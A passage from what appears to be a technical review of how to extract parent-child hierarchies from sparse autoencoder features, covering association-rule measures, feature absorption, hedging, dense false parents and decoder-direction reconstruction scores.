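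Loops can do more damage in the third step of the clean-up, which keeps only roots and the features below them. If the two dog features have no other parents, neither is a root, because each is the other's child. The step would then delete both dog features and every feature connected to the graph only through them, even if there were hundreds.

Neither Wittenmayer and colleagues nor Grandien and colleagues list a step that breaks loops, and it is unclear how often this matters. In one type of SAE, Grandien and colleagues found about 1,700 features with a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 to their closest sibling. Two features that imply each other with an unweighted confidence of 0.9 must have a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.82, so only some of these features could form loops.

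The standard repair is to merge all the features in a loop into one node before the reduction, but this again assumes transitivity. For example, suppose 11 features each fire on 1,000 tokens, the first on tokens 1 to 1,000, the second on tokens 101 to 1,100, and so on. Each neighbouring pair has a confidence of 0.9 in both directions, so all 11 would become one node, although the first and last never fire together. It is safer to merge a group only if every pair in it passes the confidence threshold in both directions.

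### Testing what a link adds

Transitive reduction checks whether a longer path exists. Data miners have instead developed tests of whether a rule predicts anything that a simpler rule doesn't. In Balcázar's example from census data, if the rule that young people have low salaries has a confidence of 75%, the same rule for young, unmarried people is interesting only if its confidence is substantially higher, perhaps 90%.

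Bayardo, Agrawal and Gunopulos (2000), in *Constraint-Based Rule Mining in Large, Dense Databases*, build this requirement into the search for rules. The measure is called improvement. For a rule with conditions X and conclusion Y, it is

improvement(X→Y) = conf(X→Y) − the highest confidence of any rule X′→Y

where X′ is X with one or more conditions removed. Data miners call a rule productive if its improvement is greater than zero. In their patent, Agrawal, Bayardo and Gunopulos, in *System and method for constraint-based rule mining in large, dense data-sets*, explain why the minimum should often be higher than zero. In dense data, adding conditions can slightly improve almost any rule in an overwhelming number of ways.

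Many rules with irrelevant conditions can pass an ordinary test. Webb took the 10,000 rules with the highest lift in half of the forestry data and tested them on the other half. When the test was whether the conditions as a whole were associated with the conclusion, 6,880 rules passed. Only 488 passed when every condition had to contribute. One of the rules that passed had 48 rejected variants, each with an irrelevant condition added.

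Each link in a feature hierarchy has only one condition, that the child fires. Removing it leaves a rule with no conditions, whose confidence is the parent's density, so improvement equals added value. Hahsler also lists confidence boost, which divides by the simpler rule's confidence instead of subtracting it and, for a single condition, equals lift.

Improvement needs a change before it can test whether a path through p makes the link from c to g redundant. The obvious approach is to treat c and p as two conditions for predicting g. But if c fires only where p does, removing p changes nothing, so the improvement can never be positive. The useful comparison is between the child and the intermediate feature:

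gain = P(g|c) − P(g|p)

Srikant and Agrawal used a similar comparison in 1995 for products arranged in a known taxonomy. If 70% of people who buy milk also buy cereal, we would expect the same of people who buy skimmed milk, so a rule for skimmed milk with 70% confidence adds nothing. They kept a specific rule only if it exceeded the value expected from the more general rule by a chosen factor. For features, the corresponding ratio is P(g|c)/P(g|p). When c fires only on tokens where p fires, this ratio is the lift between c and g on those tokens.

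The table applies these comparisons to a few invented links, with a density of 0.5% for "flying".

| Child | Intermediate feature | Candidate ancestor | Child's confidence | Baseline | Gain | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | Dog | Animal | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | The direct link is redundant |
| Sparrow | Bird | Flying | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | The direct link adds something |
| Penguin | Bird | Flying | 0 | 0.90 | −0.90 | The path is misleading |
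| Bird | None | Flying | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.895 | The link adds something |
| Dog | None | Almost always active feature | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | The link is redundant |

The baseline is the intermediate feature's confidence if an intermediate feature exists, and the ancestor's density otherwise. Transitive reduction would treat "poodle" and "sparrow" the same way and wouldn't detect the problem with "penguin". The gain test distinguishes all three cases, using counts already in the co-firing table. A rare child feature still needs a significance test.

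A minimum difference works better here than a minimum ratio. If "bird" already implies "flying" with a confidence of 0.9, no child can have a confidence more than 1.11 times as high. Requiring a ratio of 1.2 would therefore discard "sparrow" and every other child.

The gain test can also reduce the number of links to dense features without a limit on children. Suppose the dense feature in pair C fires on every animal token as well as every dog token. "Dog" then predicts it no better than "animal" does, so the test removes the redundant link from "dog" and keeps the one from "animal". Repeating this moves the dense feature's links up to the most general features that still imply it. The graph becomes much less crowded, but this doesn't show that the dense feature means anything.

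### Smaller sets of rules that keep the information

Other researchers look for the smallest set of rules from which one can recover all the others. *Mining Non-Redundant Association Rules* (Zaki, 2004) does this with closed itemsets. A set of items is closed if adding any other item reduces the number of transactions that contain the whole set. In one example, four of six bookstore customers bought books by author A, and all four also bought books by C and W. The set containing only A is not closed, because adding C and W loses no customers. A single rule, "if A, then C and W", replaces the separate rules "if A, then C" and "if A, then W".

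The closed sets preserve the exact frequency of every frequent set, and Zaki reports that they can reduce the number of rules by a factor of 3,000 or more. Zaki notes that Bastide and colleagues independently used similar ideas to propose a different definition of minimal rules. Balcázar surveys such rule bases, including one whose rules combine the smallest possible condition with a closed set.

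Closing the set that contains only "poodle" means adding every feature that fires on all the tokens where "poodle" fires. If those features are "dog", "mammal" and "animal", one rule replaces three links. Two features that fire on exactly the same tokens have the same closure, so they end up together without creating loops.

But a feature belongs to the closure of "dog" only if it fires on every dog token. "Animal" doesn't fire on 20 of the 1,000 dog tokens in pair A, so it wouldn't belong, and even one missed token would exclude it. Zaki also points out that very sparse data may have as many closed sets as frequent sets. SAE activations are sparse and full of small exceptions, so savings on the scale of those in Zaki's experiments seem unlikely.

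Exact nesting makes some confidences easy to recover. Suppose "poodle" fires on 50 tokens, all among the 1,000 where "dog" fires, which are all among the 20,000 where "animal" fires. The confidence from "animal" to "dog" is 0.05, and so is the confidence from "dog" to "poodle". Their product, 0.0025, is the confidence from "animal" to "poodle", so we don't need to store it separately. If the nesting has exceptions, this multiplication is no longer exact.

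A more flexible approach is to calculate the range of values a rule's confidence could take. *Mining Non-Derivable Association Rules* (Goethals, Muhonen and Toivonen) derives upper and lower bounds on this confidence from simpler versions of the rule. If the bounds are equal, the rule is redundant, and deleting it loses no information. On dense benchmark data, this was true of up to 99–99.99% of rules, depending on the dataset.

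We can also use the earlier bound to decide whether a direct link is redundant. If "penguin" always implies "bird", "bird" is 10 times as frequent, and "bird" implies "flying" with a confidence of 0.9, the confidence from "penguin" to "flying" could be anything from 0 to 1, so we should keep the direct count for that link. If "bird" implied some other feature with a confidence of 0.999, the confidence from "penguin" to that feature would have to be between 0.99 and 1. We could then delete the direct link and lose almost no information.

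### When to keep a redundant link

A redundant link can still be true, like "a poodle is an animal" in a graph that already links poodles to dogs and dogs to animals. Leaving such links out makes the graph easier to read for someone browsing a dictionary, but other uses may need them.

Feature naming should use the links from before transitive reduction. Wittenmayer and colleagues use a feature's parents to label it, because the decoder direction of a specific feature often contains only what its parents leave out. When they used only its own direction, a feature for baked potatoes was labelled "Inspiron", a brand of laptop. They add the parents' directions, weighting each by the confidence of the link and by how active the parent is on the child's 30 strongest patches. After transitive reduction, this sum would still include "potato" but could lose a more general feature such as "food",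 although both help to reconstruct the same patches.

Keeping direct links also protects the graph against later changes. Suppose the reduction deletes the link from "animal" to "poodle", and a researcher then removes "dog" because its examples look incoherent. "Poodle" is cut off from "animal", even though the deleted link had a confidence of 0.98. Recomputing the reduction from the full set of links would restore the connection.

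A direct link is evidence that a path holds. "Sparrow" is linked to "flying" directly as well as through "bird", whereas "penguin" is linked to it only through "bird". A sensible compromise is to draw the reduced graph but store the direct confidence for every ancestor-descendant pair, and to mark any path whose direct confidence falls below the threshold. Readers could then see that the path from "flying" to "penguin" needs checking without looking at every link that the reduction removed.

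## How SAE training changes the counts

Even the direct confidence between two features can mislead, because it depends on when the features fire, which may differ from when their concepts are present. SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, and the SAE can often do without a parent feature when its child fires. An "animal" feature may therefore not fire on some dog tokens, although the implication test assumes it fires on all of them.

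### How a child absorbs its parent

Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" with orthogonal unit vectors u and v. Every dog is an animal, so a dog token has the activation u + v, while a token about any other animal has the activation u. The obvious SAE has one feature for each vector and activates both on dog tokens.

Chanin and colleagues prove that another solution has a lower loss. They use a number δ, between 0 and 1, for how much of the parent's direction moves into the child's decoder:

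| Feature | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Activation on other animals | Activation on dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent ("animal") | u − δv | u | 1 | 1 − δ |
| Child ("dog") | v | v + δu | 0 | 1 |

The reconstruction of a dog token is

(1 − δ)u + (v + δu) = u + v

so it is exact for every δ. The total activation on that token, however, is 2 − δ. An SAE that penalizes total activation therefore benefits from every increase in δ. If the penalty counts active features instead, the whole benefit comes at δ = 1, where the parent stops firing on dogs and one feature does the work of two.

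Many SAEs also require every decoder direction to have length 1. The child then needs an activation of √2 to produce u + v, so the total falls from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1. This reduction occurs on every dog token, so the incentive is strongest for common children.

The proof compares solutions of one form and doesn't show that training finds them. Chanin and colleagues tested whether it does, using artificial data with four concepts, each with its own direction in a 50-dimensional space. The first concept was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. An SAE with four features recovered all four concepts perfectly when they occurred independently.

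The researchers then allowed the second concept (the child) to occur only with the first (the parent), still on 5% of inputs. The SAE learned the two unrelated concepts as before, but the parent's feature now fired only when the child was absent, and the child's decoder direction was a mixture of both concepts. As a result, the confidence from child to parent is 0 when measured on the SAE's features, although it is 1 for the concepts themselves.

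This SAE penalized total activation, but the result doesn't depend on that penalty. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a BatchTopK SAE, which has none. There, absorption frees one of the K active slots, which the SAE can use to reconstruct something else.

### Hard and soft absorption

In hard absorption, the parent doesn't fire at all on inputs where the child also represents the parent's feature. In soft absorption, the parent still fires on those inputs, but more weakly than it would without the child. Chanin and colleagues call these full and partial absorption.

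Soft absorption appeared when they let the strength of the parent concept vary:

| Parent concept | Child concept | Parent feature | Child feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child's feature supplies about 0.78 of the parent's direction each time, and the parent's feature adds whatever is missing. If the parent concept's strength is below 0.78, nothing is missing and the parent's feature stays at zero. The same pair of features can therefore show soft absorption on one input and hard absorption on another.

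At a cutoff of zero, soft absorption leaves confidence unchanged, since an activation of 0.22 counts as firing. At a cutoff of 0.3, the parent wouldn't count as firing on any of the three inputs with the child. Masked cosine similarity can also miss soft absorption, because scaling the parent's activations on the child's inputs by a constant factor doesn't change the cosine.

Soft absorption can occur even when inclusion is imperfect. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's feature activated at 0.67 on inputs with both concepts and at 1.00 on inputs with the parent alone.

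### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using the first letters of words, because the correct answers are known. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples, to read the first letter from a model's activations. They compared the probes with features from Gemma Scope, a public suite of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

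One feature seemed to represent "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81, which combines precision (the share of a feature's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of the concept's inputs on which it fires). But the feature didn't fire on "short", where a feature for that word fired instead.

The "short" feature's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Setting it to zero had by far the largest effect of any feature on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the part of its direction that matched the probe, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model was still using the fact that "short" starts with S, even though the main feature for that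 fact didn't fire.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. Absorption was more common in SAEs with more features and in those with a lower L0. The paper's measure probably underestimates absorption, because it only counts cases in which the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes its place.

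SAEs with a high L0 also tended to learn first-letter features with higher recall and lower precision than SAEs with a low L0. A higher L0 may therefore help true parents pass the implication test, but it also makes features fire where their concepts are absent, which can create false links.

### Narrow SAEs mix correlated concepts

Giving an SAE fewer features reduces absorption but makes hedging worse. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE without room for two correlated concepts tends to hedge, mixing some of one into the feature for the other. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error rather than from the pressure to activate few features at once, which causes absorption.

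Consider an SAE with only one feature. Suppose the activation is u on 20% of inputs, u + v on 5% and zero otherwise. If the feature's direction is u, it reconstructs the parent concept perfectly and misses v, so the average squared error is 0.05. If its direction is instead proportional to u + sv, and we ignore the SAE's offsets, the error is

0.3 − [0.2 + 0.05(1 + s)²] / (1 + s²)

The error is lowest, at about 0.038, when s ≈ 0.24. Mixing in some of the child slightly worsens the reconstruction when the parent occurs alone, but improves it by more when both occur. When the researchers trained a one-feature SAE with these probabilities, it learned a mixture with about a quarter as much child as parent.

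In this example, hedging doesn't change where the feature fires, because the child never occurs without the parent. When concepts are only correlated, it can make the feature fire in many more places. Suppose a small SAE has a "dog" feature but no "leash" feature, and dogs are present on 400 of 1,000 leash tokens. A clean "dog" feature would fire on those 400. If its encoder also contains some of the leash direction, it may fire weakly on the other 600 too. Confidence from "leash" to "dog" would then rise from 0.4 to 1, although a leash is not a kind of dog.

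This affects hierarchies that link features in a small SAE to features in a larger one, as in Bricken et al. and Bussmann et al. The larger SAE may have its own "leash" feature, which would appear to be a child of "dog". Their masked cosine similarity gives less weight to weak firings but doesn't remove the problem. If the leash adds 0.25 to a "dog" activation that is otherwise 1 or 0, and the "leash" feature fires at constant strength, the cosine rises from 0.63 to 0.80.

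In *Feature Hedging*, a strong enough penalty on total activation prevented this kind of hedging between positively correlated concepts, because mixing them made the feature fire more often. The penalty didn't help in the hierarchical case, where the mixed feature fires no more often than a clean one.

To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 features to a copy of a trained SAE, then trained both the copy and the original further. If the old features had been mixing in concepts that now had their own features, the old decoder directions should shift along the new ones more than chance would predict. They did so at every SAE size tested, from 128 to 65,536 features, and the shifts were much larger at 4,096 features and below. In a separate SAE with 8,192 features, the researchers added a single feature, which learned to fire on links to CSS files in web pages. The old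 feature that changed most along the new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use.

Matryoshka SAEs, which Wittenmayer and colleagues use for their hierarchies, have less absorption but more hedging. The first group of features has to reconstruct the input on its own, so a specific feature outside the group can't take the place of a general feature in it. But the group is in effect a narrow SAE, which increases hedging. *Feature Hedging* therefore gives the smaller groups less weight in the loss. With each group weighted at about 0.75 times the next larger one, the SAEs did better than standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmarks. The researchers don't expect one setting to remove both problems for every feature.

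### Competition in TopK SAEs

In a TopK SAE, a parent can also fail to fire because too many other features have higher scores. Suppose K is 3 and a token about a dog barking at night gives these scores:

| Feature | Score before selection | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5 | 5 |
| Barking | 4 | 4 |
| Night | 3 | 3 |
| Animal | 2 | 0 |

The encoder detects "animal", but the SAE sets its activation to zero. If this happens on 400 of 1,000 dog tokens, the confidence that "dog" implies "animal" is 0.6. This number depends partly on which other features are active, since the SAE would keep the same "animal" score on a token with fewer strong features.

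Unlike absorption, competition makes the reconstruction worse, because no other feature necessarily supplies the missing direction. The SAE can reduce the error by adding some of the "animal" direction to the "dog" decoder, so competition may encourage absorption. Soft absorption in turn makes competition more damaging, because a parent with a score of 0.22 is likely to be among the first features dropped.

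One can check for competition by counting positive scores before the SAE selects the top K. If "animal" has a positive score on nearly all dog tokens but often doesn't fire, competition is the likely cause. If its score is usually zero or negative, absorption is more likely, though the encoder may just fail to detect "animal" on those tokens.

### True parents can fail the test

The table shows how these effects could change the counts for a perfect parent-child pair in a sample of 1,000,000 tokens. The concept "animal" is present on 20,000 tokens, including all 1,000 dog tokens, and the "dog" feature fires on exactly those 1,000.

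| Behaviour of "animal" on dog tokens | "Animal" fires | Both fire | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires normally | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 50 |
| Soft absorption, still above the cutoff | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 50 |
| Soft absorption, below the cutoff | 19,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outranked on 400 dog tokens | 19,600 | 600 | 0.60 | 31 |
| Hard absorption on all dog tokens | 19,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

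The relation between the concepts is the same in every row, but three of the five pairs would fall below a confidence threshold of 0.9. Features in a trained SAE can therefore represent a hierarchy without having high confidence. Lift, added value and significance tests can't fix this because they use the same counts. In the last row, the features fire together fewer than the 19 times expected by chance, so these measures would make dogs and animals look negatively associated.

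A feature can also score high overall and still miss one child completely. In the last row, "animal" fires on 19,000 of 20,000 animal tokens and nowhere else, for a recall of 0.95 and an F1 score of 0.97, yet it misses every dog token. Finding this gap requires measuring recall separately on dogs.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides artificial data for studying such errors on a larger scale. The data has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions. Of these concepts, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which a child can be present only when its parent is, so the true confidence from child to parent is always 1. The data also has correlations and overlapping directions, and the test SAEs have only 4,096 features.

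The best SAEs averaged an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes given the correct labels. As in language models, a higher L0 increased recall and reduced precision. These averages show that SAE features can differ substantially from the underlying concepts even when every concept has a clean linear direction. They don't separate absorption from hedging or other errors, or measure confidence for individual links.

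Absorption may leave other evidence of the relation it hides. In the example with δ = 1, the parent's and child's decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, while their encoder directions have a cosine similarity of −0.71. Chanin and colleagues suggest using such asymmetry to detect absorption and perhaps recover hierarchies, though they note that it could have other causes. The signal may also be weak in practice, since the similarity for "short" is only 0.12.

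### The case that larger SAEs recover both

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that missing parents should reappear in large enough SAEs. In this theory, a model builds its representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, with only a few active on each input. As an SAE grows, it should recover more of these atoms, starting with the most common.

They prove a version of this for families with one parent and two children, and say that it extends to more children. A good enough SAE will have separate features whose firing closely matches the parent and each child, under these main assumptions:

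- The SAE activates as many features per input as there are active atoms.
- Whenever a parent is active, exactly one of its children is too.
- Activation strengths vary over the whole range from 0 to 1, so a child can be stronger than its parent.
- The family is common compared with all the families that the SAE has no room for.

Under the first assumption, saving a feature has no benefit, because the SAE already has room for every active atom. Under the third, absorption can make the reconstruction worse. Suppose an input is au + bv and the child's decoder direction is u + v. To reconstruct the v part, the child needs an activation of b, which also supplies b units of u. If a is greater than b, the parent still has to fire to supply the rest, so absorption saves nothing. If a is less than b, the reconstruction gets worse, because the parent can't have the negative activation needed to cancel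 the excess u.

The earlier absorption proof avoids this problem by giving every concept a strength of 1. The two results rest on different assumptions, so they don't contradict each other. Real models could lie somewhere in between, as in the experiment where modest variation in strength led to soft absorption.

Peng and colleagues tested their theory by training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the decoder directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE. The researchers also looked for features that matched known hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. At every level of these hierarchies, average F1 scores were highest in one of the two largest SAE sizes.

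The most direct evidence comes from words that begin with "a". This table gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning on which the best "starts with a" feature fires:

| SAE size | K | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The parent disappears for most of its children in the middle SAE and returns in the largest. In the middle SAE, the decoder direction for "ab" contains a substantial amount of the "a" direction, as absorption predicts. But the larger SAE also has a higher K, and the dip in the middle SAE disappeared when the researchers gave the smaller SAEs the same K as the largest ones. They conclude that too low a K may be the main cause.

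This is good evidence that a parent's disappearance need not be permanent. It is less clear how far the result applies to the SAEs researchers usually use for hierarchies. The experiments used embeddings of whole texts rather than the internal activations of language models, which Peng and colleagues name as a next step. They also used labelled examples to choose the best feature and activation threshold for each concept, which isn't possible when the aim is to discover an unknown hierarchy.

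The theory also doesn't provide a simple way to tell whether an SAE is large enough or its K is right. If a pair fails the implication test, the concepts may be unrelated, or the SAE may have too few features or too low a K.

Peng and colleagues use several criteria besides confidence to extract a hierarchy from their largest SAE for Google's Gemini embedding model. They require at least 100 co-firings, a lift of at least 5, a parent that fires more often than the child, and a confidence from parent to child of at most 0.5. The lower end of the 95% interval for confidence from child to parent must be at least 0.7. Removing shortcuts leaves 114,762 links, including plausible chains such as "food", "potatoes" and "hash browns". But the "food" branch also includes a feature for a stock sentence about percent daily values, which is not a kind of food.

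### When the architecture guarantees the link

Another way to prevent missing links is to build the hierarchy into the SAE. Suppose the designer assigns every child a parent and calculates the child's activation as

f_c(x) = g_p(x) × s_c(x)

where s_c(x) is the activation the child would otherwise have, and g_p(x) is 1 if the parent fires and 0 if it doesn't. The child can then never fire without its parent, so n(p, c) = n(c) and confidence is 1 for every assigned pair whose child ever fires.

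A child feature would fire only when its parent does, even if the designer assigned parents at random. Suppose a feature that would otherwise have learned "dog" has "Arabic script" as its parent. It can't fire on English text about dogs unless the parent does too. Training might turn it into a feature for something in Arabic text, or make the parent fire more widely. Confidence would be 1 in either case, so it can't help us decide whether the concepts are related.

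Several other measures also become uninformative. Lift becomes 1 divided by the parent's density, so any rare parent has a high lift. A significance test will reject independence once the child has fired often enough, but the architecture already rules out independence. Comparing different types of SAE by the confidence of their links would automatically favour the one with this rule.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the same kind of rule in their artificial data. It is harmless there because it defines the true relations between concepts and isn't built into the SAEs they test.

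One could test whether an enforced hierarchy fits a model by training another SAE with the same rule but randomly assigned parents. If the intended hierarchy gives a much better reconstruction at the same L0, that is evidence that it matches the activations. However, if the SAE learns its parents during training, the control SAE should learn them in the same way, from data without the relation under test. Otherwise the first SAE may do better only because it had more freedom to fit the data.

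One could also check how often the parent fires when s_c(x), the child's activation before the rule applies, is positive. A high share would be informative if it clearly exceeded the parent's density. A low share would be harder to interpret, because training does little to keep s_c(x) at zero on inputs where the rule will remove the child's activation anyway.

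## Pairs that pass the test without shared meaning

SAE training can change when a feature fires. But even if every feature fired exactly where its concept is present, we couldn't tell from the firing counts whether two concepts are related in meaning, because a regularity in the corpus can produce the same counts. Some researchers therefore also compare the features' decoder directions, which removes some unrelated pairs but can also mislead.

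### Same table, same score

Confidence, lift, the Kulczynski measure and the p-value from Fisher's test are all functions of the four counts in the two-by-two table. Any such function gives the same value for two pairs with the same four counts, so no rule based on the table alone can accept a conceptual link and reject a coincidence when their counts match.

W. V. O. Quine gave a well-known example of this problem in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). Suppose that every creature with a heart has kidneys, and vice versa. The terms "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" then have the same extension (they apply to the same things) but different meanings, since one is about pumping blood and the other about filtering it. If a vision model had an accurate feature for each term, both would fire on the same pictures. So would accurate features for "sofa" and "couch". If sofas were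 as common in the corpus as creatures with hearts, the two pairs would have identical co-activation tables, although only "sofa" and "couch" are synonyms.

The same problem affects parents. "Noun" and the dense feature in pair C can have identical counts with "dog".

One response is to define concepts by their attributes as well as their instances. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) does this with formal concept analysis, which treats a concept as a set of objects together with all the attributes they share. Birds of prey, for instance, have the attributes of birds and also hunt. This describes concepts more fully, but it still starts from a table of which objects have which attributes. If "has a heart" and "has kidneys" are true of the same animals, their columns are identical, and every concept that includes one attribute includes the other. In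 Xiong's experiments, GPT-4o chose the attributes and filled in the table, so the knowledge of what the attributes mean came from outside the table.

### Would a larger corpus separate them?

A large and varied corpus should contain exceptions to accidental regularities, such as dogs always wearing collars, but a pair can still pass the test despite a few exceptions. If a child fires on 1,000 inputs and the parent fires on all of them, confidence stays above 0.9 until the corpus gains 112 inputs on which the child fires without the parent. Whether it contains that many depends on what people happen to write about or photograph.

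Some pairs have no real counterexamples. If Quine's supposition is true, no photograph shows a real animal that has a heart but no kidneys, or kidneys but no heart. Writers can describe an imaginary creature with only one of the two, but they rarely do. For "equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle", even an imaginary counterexample is impossible, because every triangle with equal sides has equal angles.

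If a language model's features respond to words rather than to creatures, the test does separate Quine's pair, because a "heart" feature fires on text about hearts, a "kidney" feature fires on text about kidneys, and the two rarely fire together. But the test then measures which things people discuss together, which is a poor guide to which concepts include others. For example, an article about owls may never mention birds, even though all owls are birds.

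A larger corpus also won't help when the overlap comes from the features themselves. If a parent feature's encoder makes it fire weakly on political words, it will keep doing so on new text, so a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the same misleading number.

### What dense features respond to

Dense features are especially likely to become false parents. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. To test whether these features are an artifact of SAE training, they removed the dense features' directions from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned far fewer dense features than an SAE trained with the directions of equally many ordinary features removed instead. The density therefore seems to come from the language model.

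Sun and colleagues identified several kinds of dense feature. The last column of this table gives invented examples of child features that each kind might cover.

| Kind | What it tracks | Possible child |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Document titles |
| Context-binding | A main topic, which differs from text to text | A term from one long article |
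| Nullspace | In some cases, the model's uncertainty about the next token | "The", which many words can follow |
| Alphabet | The first letter of likely next tokens | "United", when "States" is likely to follow |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | "Dog" |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Almost anything |

"Dog" is a reasonable child of a meaningful-word feature if the hierarchy includes parts of speech. Most of the other links would be misleading, even though the parent does something useful in the model. For example, a title usually comes early in a document, but it isn't a kind of early position. Context-binding features have no single concept that could be a parent. One pair seemed to separate casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from press conferences in another.

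Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. High density is therefore a reason to inspect a parent feature, but not to delete it automatically.

They also found that dense features tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so that one fires on each side of a single line through activation space. This may help explain spurious links, because the tokens that activate a narrow feature have similar activations and could easily all fall on the same side of such a line. A dense feature would then fire on all of the narrow feature's tokens or none of them, instead of on a share equal to its density.

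### Two false parents in trained SAEs

Cao and colleagues report a case much like pair C. The parent's decoder direction is close to the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. The parent fires on about 20% of tokens and has no clear meaning, yet most of the interpretable children they examined have a confidence of 1 with it. As in pair C, the lift is therefore 5, the minimum that Peng and colleagues required for their hierarchy.

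Cao and colleagues attribute the perfect confidence to the parent's density. But density alone would give an unrelated child a confidence of about 0.2, so something else must be involved, possibly the one-sided firing just described or the architecture. The feature comes from a Tree SAE, the design Cao and colleagues propose, in which a child can fire only when its assigned parent does.

In their other main example, the parent is a non-dense feature that responds to time words such as "today" and "morning". The implication test gives it three children. Two are for more specific uses of time words, including one for "Monday". The third fires on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", where the time feature is only weakly active.

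Raising the parent's cutoff would remove this link, but it could also remove real ones in which soft absorption weakens the parent.

This example also comes from a Tree SAE. If the political feature was assigned to the time feature as its child, it could have specialized in tokens on which the time feature fires by accident, because a child can fire wherever its parent's activation is above zero, however slightly. The problem also occurs in Matryoshka SAEs. Cao and colleagues found a parent in one that had two children at a confidence of about 0.98, and one of those children represented an unrelated concept.

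### The reconstruction condition

To reject such pairs, Cao and colleagues add a requirement about directions. Their reconstruction score for a parent p and a child c is

S(p, c) = min(d\* · d_c, d\* · d_p)

where d_c and d_p are the decoder directions of the child and the parent, and d\* is the true direction of the child's concept in the model's activations. All three vectors have length 1, so each product is a cosine similarity. The score is high only if both features point partly towards the child's concept.

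Suppose u is a direction shared by all animals, v is a perpendicular direction specific to dogs, and the true direction for "dog" lies halfway between them. If the parent's decoder direction is u and the child's is v, each has a cosine of 0.71 with the "dog" direction, and the score is also 0.71. A dense feature perpendicular to both u and v would score 0. If the child has absorbed its parent and its decoder direction is halfway between u and v, its cosine rises to 1, but the score stays at 0.71. Comparing directions can therefore still reveal a link that doesn't show up in the counts because of absorption. But Cao and colleagues would reject the pair, because they also require high confidence.

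Cao and colleagues estimate d\* by training a linear probe to distinguish the tokens on which the child fires from all other tokens. They use the probe's weights as the estimate.

The dense parent's direction had a low similarity to all ten probes trained for its highest-confidence children, ranking only within roughly the top 20,000 of the SAE's 24,576 features. The time feature's similarity was among the highest in the dictionary for its two time-related children and much lower for the political one.

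Using the child's encoder direction would be simpler, but it wouldn't work. Cao and colleagues analyse a parent and child that always fire together on the child's concept. If k is the cosine between their decoder directions, and k is small, training leads to a child encoder of about

e_c ≈ d_c − k d_p

The child's encoder subtracts the parent's direction because the parent already supplies that part of the reconstruction. Its product with the parent's decoder direction is therefore k − k, or about 0, whether or not the concepts are related.

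Comparing the two decoder directions isn't much better. For pairs with perfect confidence, the average similarity between the directions was only 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a TopK SAE. A child's decoder mostly contains what its parent's leaves out, so the two can overlap little even when the pair is correct.

### "Mon" and "Monday"

Comparing directions alone can also give the wrong parent. Cao and colleagues found a feature that fires on "Mon" and "Poly", which they interpret as numerical prefixes. This feature ranked second in the dictionary for similarity to the "Monday" probe, and the time feature ranked third. A researcher who used only the reconstruction score would therefore choose the prefix feature as the parent of "Monday".

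This is probably because a model's activations contain information about spelling as well as meaning, and "Mon" begins both "Monday" and words such as "monologue". Cao and colleagues conclude that confidence is still needed to check that the parent is general enough to cover the child, while the reconstruction score checks that their meanings are related.

### What the probe measures

The reconstruction score is not fully independent of co-activation, because the probe is trained on the child's firings. If a feature labelled "dog" also fires on wolves, the probe finds a direction for both dogs and wolves. If the parent fires on every token where the child fires, the parent's decoder direction is also part of the SAE's reconstruction of all those tokens.

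Cao and colleagues report that, in ordinary TopK SAEs, children with higher confidence more often satisfy the reconstruction condition, and they take this as evidence that real hierarchical pairs tend to satisfy it. But a parent that fires on more of the child's tokens also contributes its direction to more of the examples that define the child, so we would expect some relationship between confidence and the condition whether or not the pairs are hierarchical.

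Shared context can therefore still produce false links. In the earlier example, an indentation feature fires on 95% of code tokens and a loop feature fires only in code. Suppose a genuine "code" feature fired on the same tokens as the indentation feature, equally strongly, and their directions were otherwise interchangeable. A probe for loops would give both features the same score. The probe helps when the proposed parent fires weakly or its direction has little to do with the child, but not when an unrelated property is strongly present wherever the child is.

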